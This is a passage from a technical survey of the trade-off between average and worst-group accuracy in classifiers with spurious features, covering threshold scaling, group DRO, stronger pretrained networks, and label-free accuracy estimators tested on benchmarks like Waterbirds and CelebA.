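How much average accuracy a classifier loses by ignoring the attribute depends on how well the core features predict the label. In the two-feature example, suppose the classifier can identify the attribute perfectly, the attribute agrees with the label 95% of the time, and the labels are equally common. The next table compares a classifier that ignores the attribute with the one that has the highest average accuracy, where $k$ is the strength of the core feature.

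| $k$ | Ignoring the attribute: every group | Highest average: majority | Highest average: minority | Highest average: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 99.3% | 31.8% | 96.0% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 99.7% | 89.7% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 99.87% | 99.98% | 99.4% | 99.95% |

Ignoring the spurious attribute lowers average accuracy by 12 points when the core feature is weak, but by less than a tenth of a point when the core feature is strong. The trade-off therefore exists in principle but can be too small to matter.

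The trade-off also disappears if the average gives every group equal weight. At $k=1$, the classifier that ignores the attribute has a group-balanced accuracy of 84.1%, compared with 65.6% for the one that uses it. Garg and colleagues prove that, in a model with two Gaussian features, a single linear classifier minimizes worst-group error only by discarding the spurious feature entirely. In such cases the same classifier is best for both WGA and group-balanced accuracy.

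The trade-off also depends on whether the label is part of the group definition. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) considers groups defined by an attribute alone, such as all men and all women. It shows that one classifier can be the best for every such group if the attribute gives no further information about the label once the input is known. The same is nearly true if the input reveals the attribute, because the classifier can then treat each group separately. It can't treat blond men and non-blond men separately, because telling them apart is the task. In uncertain cases, answering "blond" more often raises accuracy for blond men and lowers it for non-blond men. The satellite-image groups are defined by region alone, which may be another reason why average and worst-region accuracy rise together there.

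### Adapting to a new group mix

Sun and colleagues turned their formula into a method for adapting a trained classifier to new data without retraining it. It has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the label and the attribute together, and adjust its outputs so that they are reliable as probabilities.
2. Estimate the new group shares from unlabeled inputs. Start with the training shares, compute each input's group probabilities, average these to get new shares, and repeat until the shares settle.
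3. Put the estimated shares into the formula and predict the most probable label.

The first test used colored handwritten digits, labeled by whether the digit was below five, with color as the spurious feature. Color and label were strongly correlated in the training data, and the 21 test mixtures ranged from perfect correlation to perfect correlation in the opposite direction. ERM got steadily worse as the test mixture moved away from the training mixture. Classifiers designed to ignore color did about equally well on every mixture.

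The adapted classifier's results formed a U shape. When color and label were unrelated, it matched the classifiers that ignored color. It beat them everywhere else, because a reversed correlation is as informative as the original one. The researchers found the same pattern on chest X-rays, where the label was fluid around the lungs and the attribute was the patient's sex. So a classifier that ignores the attribute is a safe choice when the group mix is unknown, but it is less accurate than an adapted one when the mix is known or can be estimated.

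Across the four benchmarks, the benefit of adaptation was larger where group shares changed more. On Waterbirds, average test accuracy was 95.2% with adaptation and 93.2% with ERM. On CelebA and MultiNLI, where group shares barely change, adaptation was within half a point of ERM. On CivilComments it was three points lower, which the researchers attribute to ERM having learned features suited to the largest group.

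For WGA, they used the unadapted version, which treats all groups as equally common. It scored 88.4% on Waterbirds and 84.7% on CelebA. These figures and the averages come from different classifiers, because the researchers also tuned separately for each measure. Treating each pair of figures as the results of one model would make the trade-off look smaller than it is.

### Moving the threshold of one trained network

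Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, studied how far a trained network can go without any change to its weights. They multiply each class score by a constant and predict the class with the highest result. With two classes, only the ratio of the constants matters, so this amounts to moving the decision threshold. The procedure is:

1. Train a network in the usual way.
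2. Try 401 scaling factors for a class, from $1.05^{-200}$ to $1.05^{200}$, and record the average accuracy and WGA for each on group-labeled validation images.
3. Choose the factor that is best for the desired measure and apply it to the test images.

Plotting all the results for one network gives a curve. Its *frontier* is the set of points that no other point exceeds in both average and worst-group accuracy. The table shows two of the chosen points for an ERM-trained ResNet-18 on CelebA, averaged over three runs.

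| Classifier | Average | Group-balanced | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, usual threshold | 95.5% | 77.7% | 34.5% |
| ERM, scaled for average accuracy | 95.8% | 81.7% | 45.0% |
| ERM, scaled for WGA | 92.2% | 91.1% | 82.1% |
| Group DRO | 93.2% | 92.0% | 88.4% |

Scaling for worst-group accuracy raised it by 48 points and lowered average accuracy by 3.3 points. The usual threshold wasn't quite the best one even for average accuracy, so moving it slightly improved both.

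The three ERM rows have identical features, yet their worst-group accuracy ranges from 35% to 82%. Small differences in threshold may therefore partly explain why the trend fails among the best CelebA models in the survey by Izmailov and colleagues.

Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, give a theoretical reason to expect scaling to work. They consider the lowest loss a classifier can guarantee over a range of class mixes. If $\eta_y(x)$ is the true probability of class $y$ given the input and $\pi_y$ is the class's share of the training data, the best classifier has scores

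$$f_y(x) \propto \frac{g_y}{\pi_y}\,\eta_y(x),$$

where $g$ is one particular mix in that range. A network with accurate probabilities would therefore need only one constant per class. The theorem treats the classes themselves as the groups. When groups also depend on an attribute, the best classifier needs a separate set of constants for each attribute value.

Wei and colleagues also tested a single scaling constant on Waterbirds and CelebA. The last column of the next table shows how much of group DRO's gain over ERM came from scaling alone.

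| Benchmark | Source | ERM | Scaled ERM | Group DRO | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Seo and Han | 34.5% | 82.1% | 88.4% | 88% |
| CelebA | Wei and colleagues | 44.9% | 79.4% | 88.2% | 80% |
| CivilComments | Seo and Han | 54.5% | 65.5% | 67.7% | 83% |
| Waterbirds | Seo and Han | 76.3% | 81.6% | 88.0% | 45% |
| Waterbirds | Wei and colleagues | 70.7% | 77.1% | 89.9% | 34% |

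A threshold shift explains most of the gain on CelebA and CivilComments and less than half on Waterbirds. It doesn't explain all of the gain on CelebA, since group DRO had higher average accuracy and WGA than scaled ERM in both studies. Training with class weights did no better than scaling. Seo and Han found that a class-weighted network, with 94.2% average accuracy and 70.6% WGA, was on ERM's frontier.

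Scaling needs some validation images with group labels, but not many. Seo and Han got nearly the same WGA with a tenth of the CelebA validation set as with all of it. One percent of the set is about 200 images, perhaps two of them showing blond men. With that little data, the mean WGA was still 79.2%, but the standard deviation across runs was over ten points.

### A single score for the frontier

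To compare methods by their whole frontier, Seo and Han propose *robust coverage*. For each minimum average accuracy from 0 to 100%, they find the highest WGA that scaling can reach without falling below that minimum. Robust coverage is the mean of these values over $D=1{,}000$ levels:

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=0}^{D-1}\;\max_{s}\big\{\mathrm{WGA}(s) : A(s)\ge d/D\big\},$$

where $s$ is the scaling factor and $A$ the average accuracy. On CelebA, ERM had a robust coverage of 83.0%, JTT 77.3% and group DRO 87.3%. Before scaling, JTT's WGA had been 40 points above ERM's, so most of that advantage came from where its threshold happened to be.

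Robust coverage mostly reflects the highest WGA a method can reach and depends little on how much average accuracy the method gives up to get there. If a classifier reaches its highest WGA at an average accuracy of 92%, the measure uses that WGA for 92% of the average-accuracy levels. A developer who won't accept an average below 94%, say, would learn more from the frontier itself.

### Counting the cost on CelebA

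The following example shows why a large gain in worst-group accuracy can come with a small loss in average accuracy. The group sizes are those of the CelebA test set, but the accuracies are invented.

| Group | Test images | Before | After | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 180 | 45% | 85% | +72 |
| Blond women | 2,480 | 85% | 95% | +248 |
| Not blond | 17,302 | 98% | 95% | −519 |
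| **All images** | **19,962** | **95.9%** | **94.9%** | **−199** |

Worst-group accuracy rises by 40 points, while average accuracy falls by one point. Nearly all the new mistakes label people who aren't blond as blond, so precision for "blond" falls from 86% to 74%. Group-balanced accuracy rises from 81.5% to 92.5%.

Average accuracy falls because the classes are imbalanced. The test set has 6.5 non-blond people for every blond person, so a three-point loss on the larger class outweighs a twelve-point gain on the smaller one. If the classes were the same size, the same changes would raise average accuracy by 4.5 points. A threshold chosen for average accuracy makes a classifier less likely to predict the smaller class, whether or not it relies on gender.

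The measured drops in average accuracy were larger than in this example, at 3.3 points for Seo and Han and 4.7 for Wei and colleagues. The 4.7-point drop was in the training-weighted average, and the same shift raised the group-balanced average by 7.9 points.

### Why one threshold does less on Waterbirds

On CelebA, an ERM classifier is usually less accurate on blond men and blond women than on everyone else, so lowering the threshold for predicting "blond" helps both groups. On Waterbirds, each class has its own minority group, so predicting "waterbird" more often helps with waterbirds on land but hurts with landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy stops improving once the two groups are equally accurate. If a classifier is 60% accurate on one and 80% on the other, moving the threshold could bring both to about 71%, assuming its scores in the two groups are normally distributed with the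 same spread.

The small gain was nearly free, however. In Seo and Han's Waterbirds results, average accuracy stayed at 97.2% while WGA rose by 5.3 points.

A separate threshold for each background would avoid the conflict. The classifier could require less evidence for a waterbird on land and more on water. Seo and Han tested two versions of this idea. One groups images into 20 clusters by their features and finds a scaling factor for each cluster, without using background labels at test time. This raised WGA on Waterbirds to 89.3%, slightly above group DRO's 88.0%, but lowered average accuracy to 94.1%. The other trains a small additional classifier to recognize the background and uses a separate scaling factor for each background. It also reached 89.3% WGA.

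Menon, Rawat and Kumar, in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation* (2021), likewise used a separate threshold for each attribute value, and tried retraining only the last layer. Both corrections were competitive with changing how the whole network is trained. With these corrections, larger networks could have higher WGA as well as higher average accuracy, so some of the loss in WGA from increasing network size seems to come from the final decision rule.

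Seo and Han acknowledge that scaling doesn't remove the spurious attribute from a network's features. They suggest that robust training may not remove it either, and may mainly adjust predictions. This is consistent with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that ERM and group DRO perform about equally well after last-layer retraining. But on Waterbirds the adjustment has to depend on the background, so a single threshold can't make it.

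### Stronger networks that improve both measures

Each network has its own frontier between worst-group and average accuracy, and better features can raise the whole frontier. One can test this in practice by comparing strong networks trained with ERM to weaker ones trained with group DRO.

MultiNLI is the clearest case of both accuracies improving together. The DeBERTa-Base model that Izmailov and colleagues trained with ERM beat BERT with group DRO by 7.5 points in average accuracy and 2.7 points in worst-group accuracy. Because MultiNLI is split at random, the choice between training-weighted and raw averages can't explain the gap in average accuracy.

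For Waterbirds, Phan and colleagues list results for CLIP ViT-L/14, a large vision-language model. *A^2* (2026) reports results for several sizes of DINOv2, a family of vision transformers pretrained without labels. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) instead trains only a linear classifier on CLIP's features. The table lists average accuracy first, then WGA.

| Benchmark | Stronger network without a robust objective | Its scores | Weaker network with group DRO | Its scores |
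|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | DeBERTa-Base | 88.9% / 80.4% | BERT | 81.4% / 77.7% |
| Waterbirds | CLIP ViT-L/14, fine-tuned | 97.2% / 89.7% | ResNet-50 | 93.2% / 86.7% |
| Waterbirds | DINOv2 ViT-G | 97.8% / 92.8% | ResNet-50 | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| Waterbirds | CLIP ViT-L/14, linear classifier | 97.6% / 65.9% | ResNet-50 | 93.2% / 86.7% |
| CelebA | CLIP ViT-L/14, linear classifier | 94.7% / 28.3% | ResNet-50 | 92.9% / 86.3% |

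In the first three rows, the stronger network scores higher on both measures. The DINOv2 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because its lead in WGA is only 1.4 points, within the sampling error for 642 images. *A^2* also describes its scores as out-of-domain and labels only the earlier ResNet results "trained on Waterbirds", so the DINOv2 classifiers may never have used the skewed training images. The next smaller DINOv2 network has 96.9% average accuracy and 89.3% WGA, which does not exceed group DRO's WGA.

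The comparison also depends on the baseline. Of two ResNet-50s trained with group DRO, fine-tuned CLIP outperforms the one with 86.7% worst-group accuracy but not the one with 91.4%.

The last two rows show that strong pretraining alone doesn't ensure a high WGA. CLIP's features support a high WGA on Waterbirds, but an ordinary linear classifier trained on them gave the background too much weight. Phan and colleagues list ERM results for the same CLIP network that range from 58.1% to 84.3%, depending on which parameters were trained. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), a vision transformer trained with ERM had lower average accuracy than a ResNet-50 (90.1% against 93.6%) and lower WGA (63.1% against 74.9%).

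On CelebA, none of the ERM models in the 78-model survey came near group DRO's WGA. Phan and colleagues' method, which balances the losses of all groups during training, reached 93.2% average accuracy and 92.0% WGA with a vision transformer. With a ResNet-50 it reached 92.7% and 91.4%, so the choice of network made little difference. On Waterbirds, replacing the ResNet-50 with the vision transformer raised average accuracy from 90.9% to 96.3% and WGA from 91.9% to 93.5%.

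A better network still has a trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy. Phan and colleagues varied the group weights in their method with CLIP ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds. Equal weights gave 95.6% average accuracy and 91.9% worst-group accuracy, while more weight on the majority groups gave 97.0% and 90.2%. Both versions had higher average and worst-group accuracy than the ResNet-50 with group DRO that they list.

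### How basic is the trade-off?

Seo and Han call the trade-off between average accuracy and worst-group accuracy inherent. They observed it across repeated runs of each algorithm on CelebA and along the scaling curves. The argument for this view is that once a classifier uses all the information in its input as well as possible, any change that raises accuracy on one group must lower it on another, unless a single classifier is best for every group.

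Others argue that most classifiers are far from that point. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessments, accepts the theoretical argument but cites earlier work that improved both fairness and accuracy by collecting more data or correcting bias in existing data. The MultiNLI comparison supports this view.

Attributing the result to the threshold is compatible with a basic trade-off. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) shows that even the best possible classifiers face a trade-off between error and a measure of unfairness, and that threshold classifiers trace its frontier. The thresholds differ by group, as they would have to on Waterbirds. A developer therefore chooses a point on the frontier by moving a threshold, and the quality of the features determines how high the frontier is.

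Whether average accuracy falls can also depend on which average is used. When Kumar rebalanced Waterbirds training toward the images that the blurring test flagged, WGA rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, and accuracy on each majority group fell by one to two points. The gain on waterbirds on land would by itself outweigh those losses in the raw test average, but not in the training-weighted average.

Some methods lower each of these averages only slightly. Hill and colleagues found that last-layer retraining generally left average accuracy close to ERM's on all four benchmarks. Balancing the classes also changed average accuracy much less than it changed WGA, except when the researchers balanced them by discarding data.

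Limited data causes a further loss that the theoretical frontier doesn't include. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) study how closely a developer can approach each point on the frontier with a finite sample. They find that the shortfall affects groups unequally, and they work out how to divide a fixed number of training examples between groups. For a benchmark with 56 waterbirds on land, collecting more of them might raise both worst-group and average accuracy before any trade-off is necessary.

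## Tests of estimating worst-group accuracy without labels

To measure worst-group accuracy (WGA), a developer needs the class and the spurious attribute of every test example, and both are often missing for data from deployment. Some estimators predict accuracy from unlabeled examples by assuming that it follows a linear trend, and others use a network's own confidence. These estimators are accurate for many ordinary distribution shifts, but most rank models poorly by WGA on Waterbirds and CelebA. Agreement between networks also overestimates minority accuracy when the training data contain a spurious correlation. Class labels make it easier to choose a model, even without group labels.

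### From a line to a prediction

To predict accuracy on the shifted data $D'$ from a line, a developer needs the line's slope $a$ and its offset on probit axes. Fitting these to accuracies requires labels for $D'$, but the developer has labels only for the ordinary data $D$.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that both numbers can be estimated from agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same prediction, which requires no labels. They plotted each pair of networks' agreement on shifted data against its agreement on ordinary data. When the networks' accuracies, plotted the same way, fell on a line, the agreements fell on nearly the same line, and when the accuracies scattered, so did the agreements.

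| Shifted data | Accuracy: slope, offset | Accuracy: R-squared | Agreement: slope, offset | Agreement: R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.84, −0.22 | 0.999 | 0.86, −0.21 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.77, −0.29 | 0.999 | 0.84, −0.23 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | 0.95, −0.16 | 0.998 | 0.95, −0.12 | 0.995 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.70, −0.04 | 0.738 | 0.41, −0.09 | 0.424 |
| Tumor tissue, new hospital | 0.37, 0.05 | 0.263 | 0.38, 0.08 | 0.226 |

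The simpler of their two methods has three steps:

1. Compute the agreement of every pair of networks on the ordinary and the shifted data.
2. Fit a line to these pairs on probit axes, and check that they lie close to it.
3. Put each network's validation accuracy into the formula for the line.

For a network with 95% ordinary accuracy, the agreement line predicts 88.6% on CIFAR-10.1, and the true accuracy line gives 87.9%.

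The second method, ALine-D, also uses the agreements that involve the network in question. For a pair $f$ and $h$, it assumes that agreement and average accuracy are equally far from the line on both datasets. Writing $\bar{A}$ for the average of the two probit accuracies and $G$ for the probit of their agreement, this gives

$$\bar{A}_{D'} = G_{D'} + a\,(\bar{A}_D - G_D).$$

Each pair of networks supplies one equation, and a least-squares fit over all pairs estimates each network's accuracy. The mean error was 1.1 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 1.3 on the satellite images, but about 5 points on the wildlife and tumor images, where the check in step 2 would have warned the developer. The match between the two lines held only for neural networks. Baek and colleagues do not claim that it is universal, and their main tests did not include a minority group.

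### Estimates from confidence

A single network's confidence can also serve as an estimate. Its confidence in a prediction is the probability it gives to the class it chooses. If these probabilities were accurate, average confidence would equal accuracy, but networks are usually overconfident. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, therefore use the *difference of confidences*, or DoC. In the form that *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) uses as a baseline, the estimate is

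$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_{D'} = \mathrm{acc}_D - \big(\mathbb{E}_D[c(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{D'}[c(x)]\big),$$

where $c(x)$ is the confidence on input $x$. Overconfidence cancels out if it is equally large on both datasets.

*Average thresholded confidence*, or ATC, comes from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. It picks a threshold $t$ so that the share of validation examples below it equals the validation error, then counts the shifted examples below the same threshold:

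$$P_D\big(c(x) < t\big) = 1 - \mathrm{acc}_D, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_{D'} = 1 - P_{D'}\big(c(x) < t\big).$$

Both methods assume that a network becomes less confident where it makes more mistakes. A misleading cue weakens that connection because it can make the network confident in the wrong answer. For example, the two-feature classifier from the theory above, with a weight ratio of 0.5, is right on 91% of the majority and 67% of the minority. With 5% minority examples in the validation data, ATC would estimate its minority accuracy at 79%. DoC would estimate about 83% if the classifier's confidence were accurate on the majority. Both estimates are correctly below the overall accuracy of 90%, but still well above the true minority accuracy of 67%.

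Garg and colleagues prove that ATC can estimate accuracy exactly when a spurious correlation changes, but under conditions that seldom hold in practice. In their model, the core feature is uniformly distributed and always identifies the label. Suppose it contributes between 0.1 and 1.1 to a classifier's score in the correct direction, while the spurious cue adds 0.5 in the majority and subtracts 0.5 in the minority. Majority scores then run from 0.6 to 1.6 and are all correct. Minority scores run from −0.4 to 0.6, so 40% are wrong. ATC sets its threshold at a distance of 0.2 from zero. No majority scores and 40% of minority scores are closer to zero than that, so ATC's estimate matches the true error rate in both groups.

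Half of the examples below the threshold are correct and half of the mistakes lie above it, but these two errors cancel, so the estimate is right. If the core feature reached only 0.6 in the new data, 80% of minority predictions would be wrong and ATC would estimate 60%. In the two-feature example, the majority also contains mistakes, so the threshold mostly reflects the majority's mistakes.

No estimator can avoid such assumptions. Garg and colleagues show that, without restrictions on the classifier, unlabeled data determine its accuracy only if they also determine the correct probabilities of the labels. On Waterbirds they do not, because the same photograph of an ambiguous bird on land can have a 14% chance of showing a waterbird under the training mix and a 100% chance in the group of waterbirds on land.

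In the ATC paper's own tests, ATC's accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.7 points on satellite images and 1.6 on product reviews, but 7.1 on CivilComments. On CivilComments, DoC was off by 11 points and agreement between two networks by 17.

### Two networks with the same mistake

Agreement has a similar weakness. Suppose two networks both rely on the background, and a developer runs them on 100 photographs of waterbirds on land.

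| | Second network right | Second network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First network right** | 32 | 8 |
| **First network wrong** | 10 | 50 |

Of 100 images, the first network is right on 40 and the second on 42. They give the same answer on 82, because with two classes, two wrong answers always match. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on only about 52. Two networks with 90% accuracy and independent mistakes would also agree on 82%, so the developer can't tell the two situations apart without labels.

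Liang and colleagues looked for this effect in their 500 models per dataset by comparing the models' accuracies with how often randomly chosen pairs agreed. Agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly on the three datasets without a spurious correlation. On the three with a spurious correlation, including Waterbirds, agreement formed a curve above the accuracy curve, so using it to estimate accuracy would systematically give overestimates. They attribute this to the models learning the same cue to different degrees, which means their errors are no longer independent.

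The number of classes could explain part of the contrast. All three datasets with a spurious correlation have two classes, while PACS has seven and OfficeHome has 65, so two wrong models have many ways to disagree on PACS and OfficeHome. The second version of Modified-CIFAR4 is the better comparison because it has two classes and no spurious correlation, and agreement matched accuracy there too.

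The agreement points on the spurious datasets also followed a curve, so Baek and colleagues' check would sometimes have given a warning. It would be less reliable for a collection of well-trained models, because they could all lie on the rising part of the curve, where the points look nearly straight but agreement could still be too high.

### ODP-Bench

The largest test of such estimators is *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,444 trained models, 29 shifted datasets and ten estimators. For each dataset, the researchers ranked the models by estimated and by true accuracy and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings. This is easier than predicting accuracy itself, because an estimator that is always ten points too high can still get a perfect score.

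The unlabeled test set was a fixed group of 642 waterbirds on land for Waterbirds and a fixed group of 180 blond men for CelebA. The table compares these with CIFAR-10-C, which contains artificially corrupted images, and with the satellite images.

| Estimator | What it uses | CIFAR-10-C | Satellite images | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | Confidence above a threshold | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
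| DoC | Change in average confidence | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Agreement | Agreement between models | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Nuclear norm | Confidence and variety of predictions | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| MaNo | Size of the prediction matrix | 0.84 | −0.31 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Dispersion | Separation of predicted classes | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Neighborhood invariance | Stability when images change slightly | 0.82 | 0.30 | −0.19 | 0.03 |
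| MDE | Energy of the network's outputs | −0.83 | −0.67 | 0.04 | −0.35 |
| COT | Distance between class shares | 0.98 | 0.68 | −0.96 | −0.92 |
| COTT | COT with a threshold | 0.99 | 0.96 | −0.88 | −0.83 |
| **Mean** | | **0.746** | **0.435** | **0.059** | **0.042** |

Only DoC exceeded a correlation of 0.7 on Waterbirds, and no estimator did on CelebA. DoC's result on Waterbirds is not a reason to trust it on other datasets, because its correlation was −0.75 on the worst group of the chest X-ray dataset CheXpert. A developer without labels can't know in advance whether a new dataset will behave like Waterbirds or like CheXpert.

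The result may also be partly due to luck. The 30 models for each of these datasets combine two architectures, three kinds of pretraining and five random seeds, so there are only six distinct combinations apart from the seed. If seeds made no difference, a correlation across those six points would have to reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and the researchers tested ten estimators, which raises the odds of a high correlation by chance. On CelebA, sampling error on 180 photographs also makes the true ranking less certain.

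Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence causes the failures, since ERM models tend to classify blond men as non-blond with high confidence. But the images in each fixed group also all belong to one class, unlike those in ordinary test sets, and this could explain the failures too. To separate the two explanations, the researchers tested five of the estimators on single classes from PACS, where no strong cue misleads the models. The mean correlation was about 0.73, compared with 0.29 on Waterbirds and 0.28 on CelebA for the same five estimators. This is the study's best evidence that these estimators fail because of spurious correlations rather than single-class test sets.

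The CivilComments row in ODP-Bench concerns accuracy over the whole test set, not WGA, since its 133,782 comments are the default test split. ATC and agreement both score about 0.8 there, but those scores don't show how well either method estimates WGA.

### Why some estimators rank models backward

A correlation of −0.96 is an almost perfectly reversed ranking, and COT's design explains it. COT measures how far the mix of predicted classes in the test data is from the true mix in the validation data, and estimates more errors when the distance is larger. On Waterbirds, 22% of the validation images show waterbirds, while every image in the worst group does. If predictions are treated as certain, a network that correctly labels 60% of the group "waterbird" is 38 points from the validation mix, and one that correctly labels 90% is 68 points away. COT therefore ranks the better network lower.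 Yu and colleagues point out that COT and COTT assume only a small change in class shares, and that comparing them on these groups may be unfair.

These two estimators lower the averages considerably, but even without them the mean correlation is only about 0.30 on Waterbirds and 0.27 on CelebA, far too low to choose a model by. MDE distorts the comparison in the other direction because it ranks models backward on most datasets, including CIFAR-10-C. Reversing its sign would raise the CIFAR-10-C mean to 0.91.

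A developer who knew that every test image shows a waterbird could reverse COT's ranking but wouldn't need an estimator at all, because accuracy on the group would be the share of images that the network calls "waterbird". Anyone who has collected a group defined by a label already knows that label. In practice, the minority images are mixed in with the rest, and a developer would first have to find them, which is a step that ODP-Bench leaves out.

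### Newer approaches

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) adjust confidence separately for each class. Ordinary adjustments apply one correction to the whole validation set. Common classes dominate that set, so confidence can remain too low or too high on rare classes. Their tool, MOVAL, also combines several confidence scores and estimates measures such as precision and sensitivity. In tests on natural and medical images, it cut estimation error for classification by 43%.

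Those tests concern changes in how images are acquired, such as a different scanner. MOVAL could help on CelebA to the extent that errors there come from the rarity of blond people. But without labels, a correction can depend only on the network's outputs. Blond men whom the network calls non-blond would get the same correction as thousands of people who are not blond, so the network's errors on these men would stay hidden.

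If a developer knows the cue, creating the missing examples may be more promising. In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, Mansouri (2026) cut waterbirds out of water scenes and pasted them onto new water and land backgrounds, which leaves the class labels valid because the bird does not change. Accuracy was 93.2% on water and 40.6% on land, so the experiment revealed the failure without any original photographs of waterbirds on land. The method requires labeled images, a way to cut out the birds, and a correct guess about which cue matters.

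Mansouri also tried to predict which correctly classified birds the model would misclassify after the change. Adding information about the background to several measures of confidence raised average precision, a score between 0 and 1, by 0.026. This small gain shows that the confidence measures did not fully reflect the model's dependence on the background.

### Choosing a model with class labels only

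Developers often have validation data with class labels but no record of the spurious attribute, so they can compute accuracy on each class but not WGA. Yang and colleagues tested how well different validation scores work for deciding when to stop training. The table shows how much test WGA is lost by using each score, in percentage points, compared with the best stopping point. The average covers the four datasets shown and two medical ones.

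| Validation score | CelebA | CivilComments | MetaShift | CheXpert | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Mean accuracy over classes | 4.4 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Smallest gap between class accuracies | 6.1 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Overall AUC | 12.2 | 8.2 | 3.2 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 13.7 | 1.9 | 30.9 | 15.0 |

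Choosing by worst-class accuracy lost 1.8 points on average, compared with 15.0 for overall accuracy. The losses varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points on CelebA, so a single choice can still turn out badly.

Choosing a model by worst-class accuracy works when the worst group belongs to a rare class on which the model does poorly. In the invented CelebA example above, the change that helped blond men lowered average accuracy by one point but raised accuracy on all blond people from 82% to 94%. A developer using worst-class accuracy would choose the changed classifier without knowing anyone's gender, while one using average accuracy would keep the original. The choice of score hardly mattered on MetaShift, which has little class imbalance.

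It should fail when a class does well as a whole but contains a small group that does badly. Consider two classifiers for which waterbirds are the worst class:

| Classifier | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | All waterbirds, 5% on land | All waterbirds, half on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98% | 50% | 95.6% | 74.0% |
| Second | 95% | 80% | 94.3% | 87.5% |

When the validation set has the same background mix as the training data, worst-class accuracy is higher for the first classifier, even though its WGA is 30 points lower. The standard Waterbirds validation set avoids this problem only because Sagawa and colleagues balanced its backgrounds, which required group information. MultiNLI has a milder form of the same problem. Only 2.9% of neutral pairs contain a negation word, so a ten-point drop in accuracy on those pairs lowers accuracy on the class by 0.3 points. Neither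 benchmark is among the six in the table.

A developer can instead try to recover the groups from the network's behavior. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues use classification trees to split each class into easy and hard examples, and tune their hyperparameters by a worst-group score over the groups the method finds. When Kumar rebalanced Waterbirds training with the true group labels instead of the images flagged by the blurring test, WGA reached 85.8%, so using the flagged images had achieved about four fifths of the gain from using true labels. If the search does not detect a minority that the network misclassifies, a validation score over the groups it did find will not reveal the failure either.
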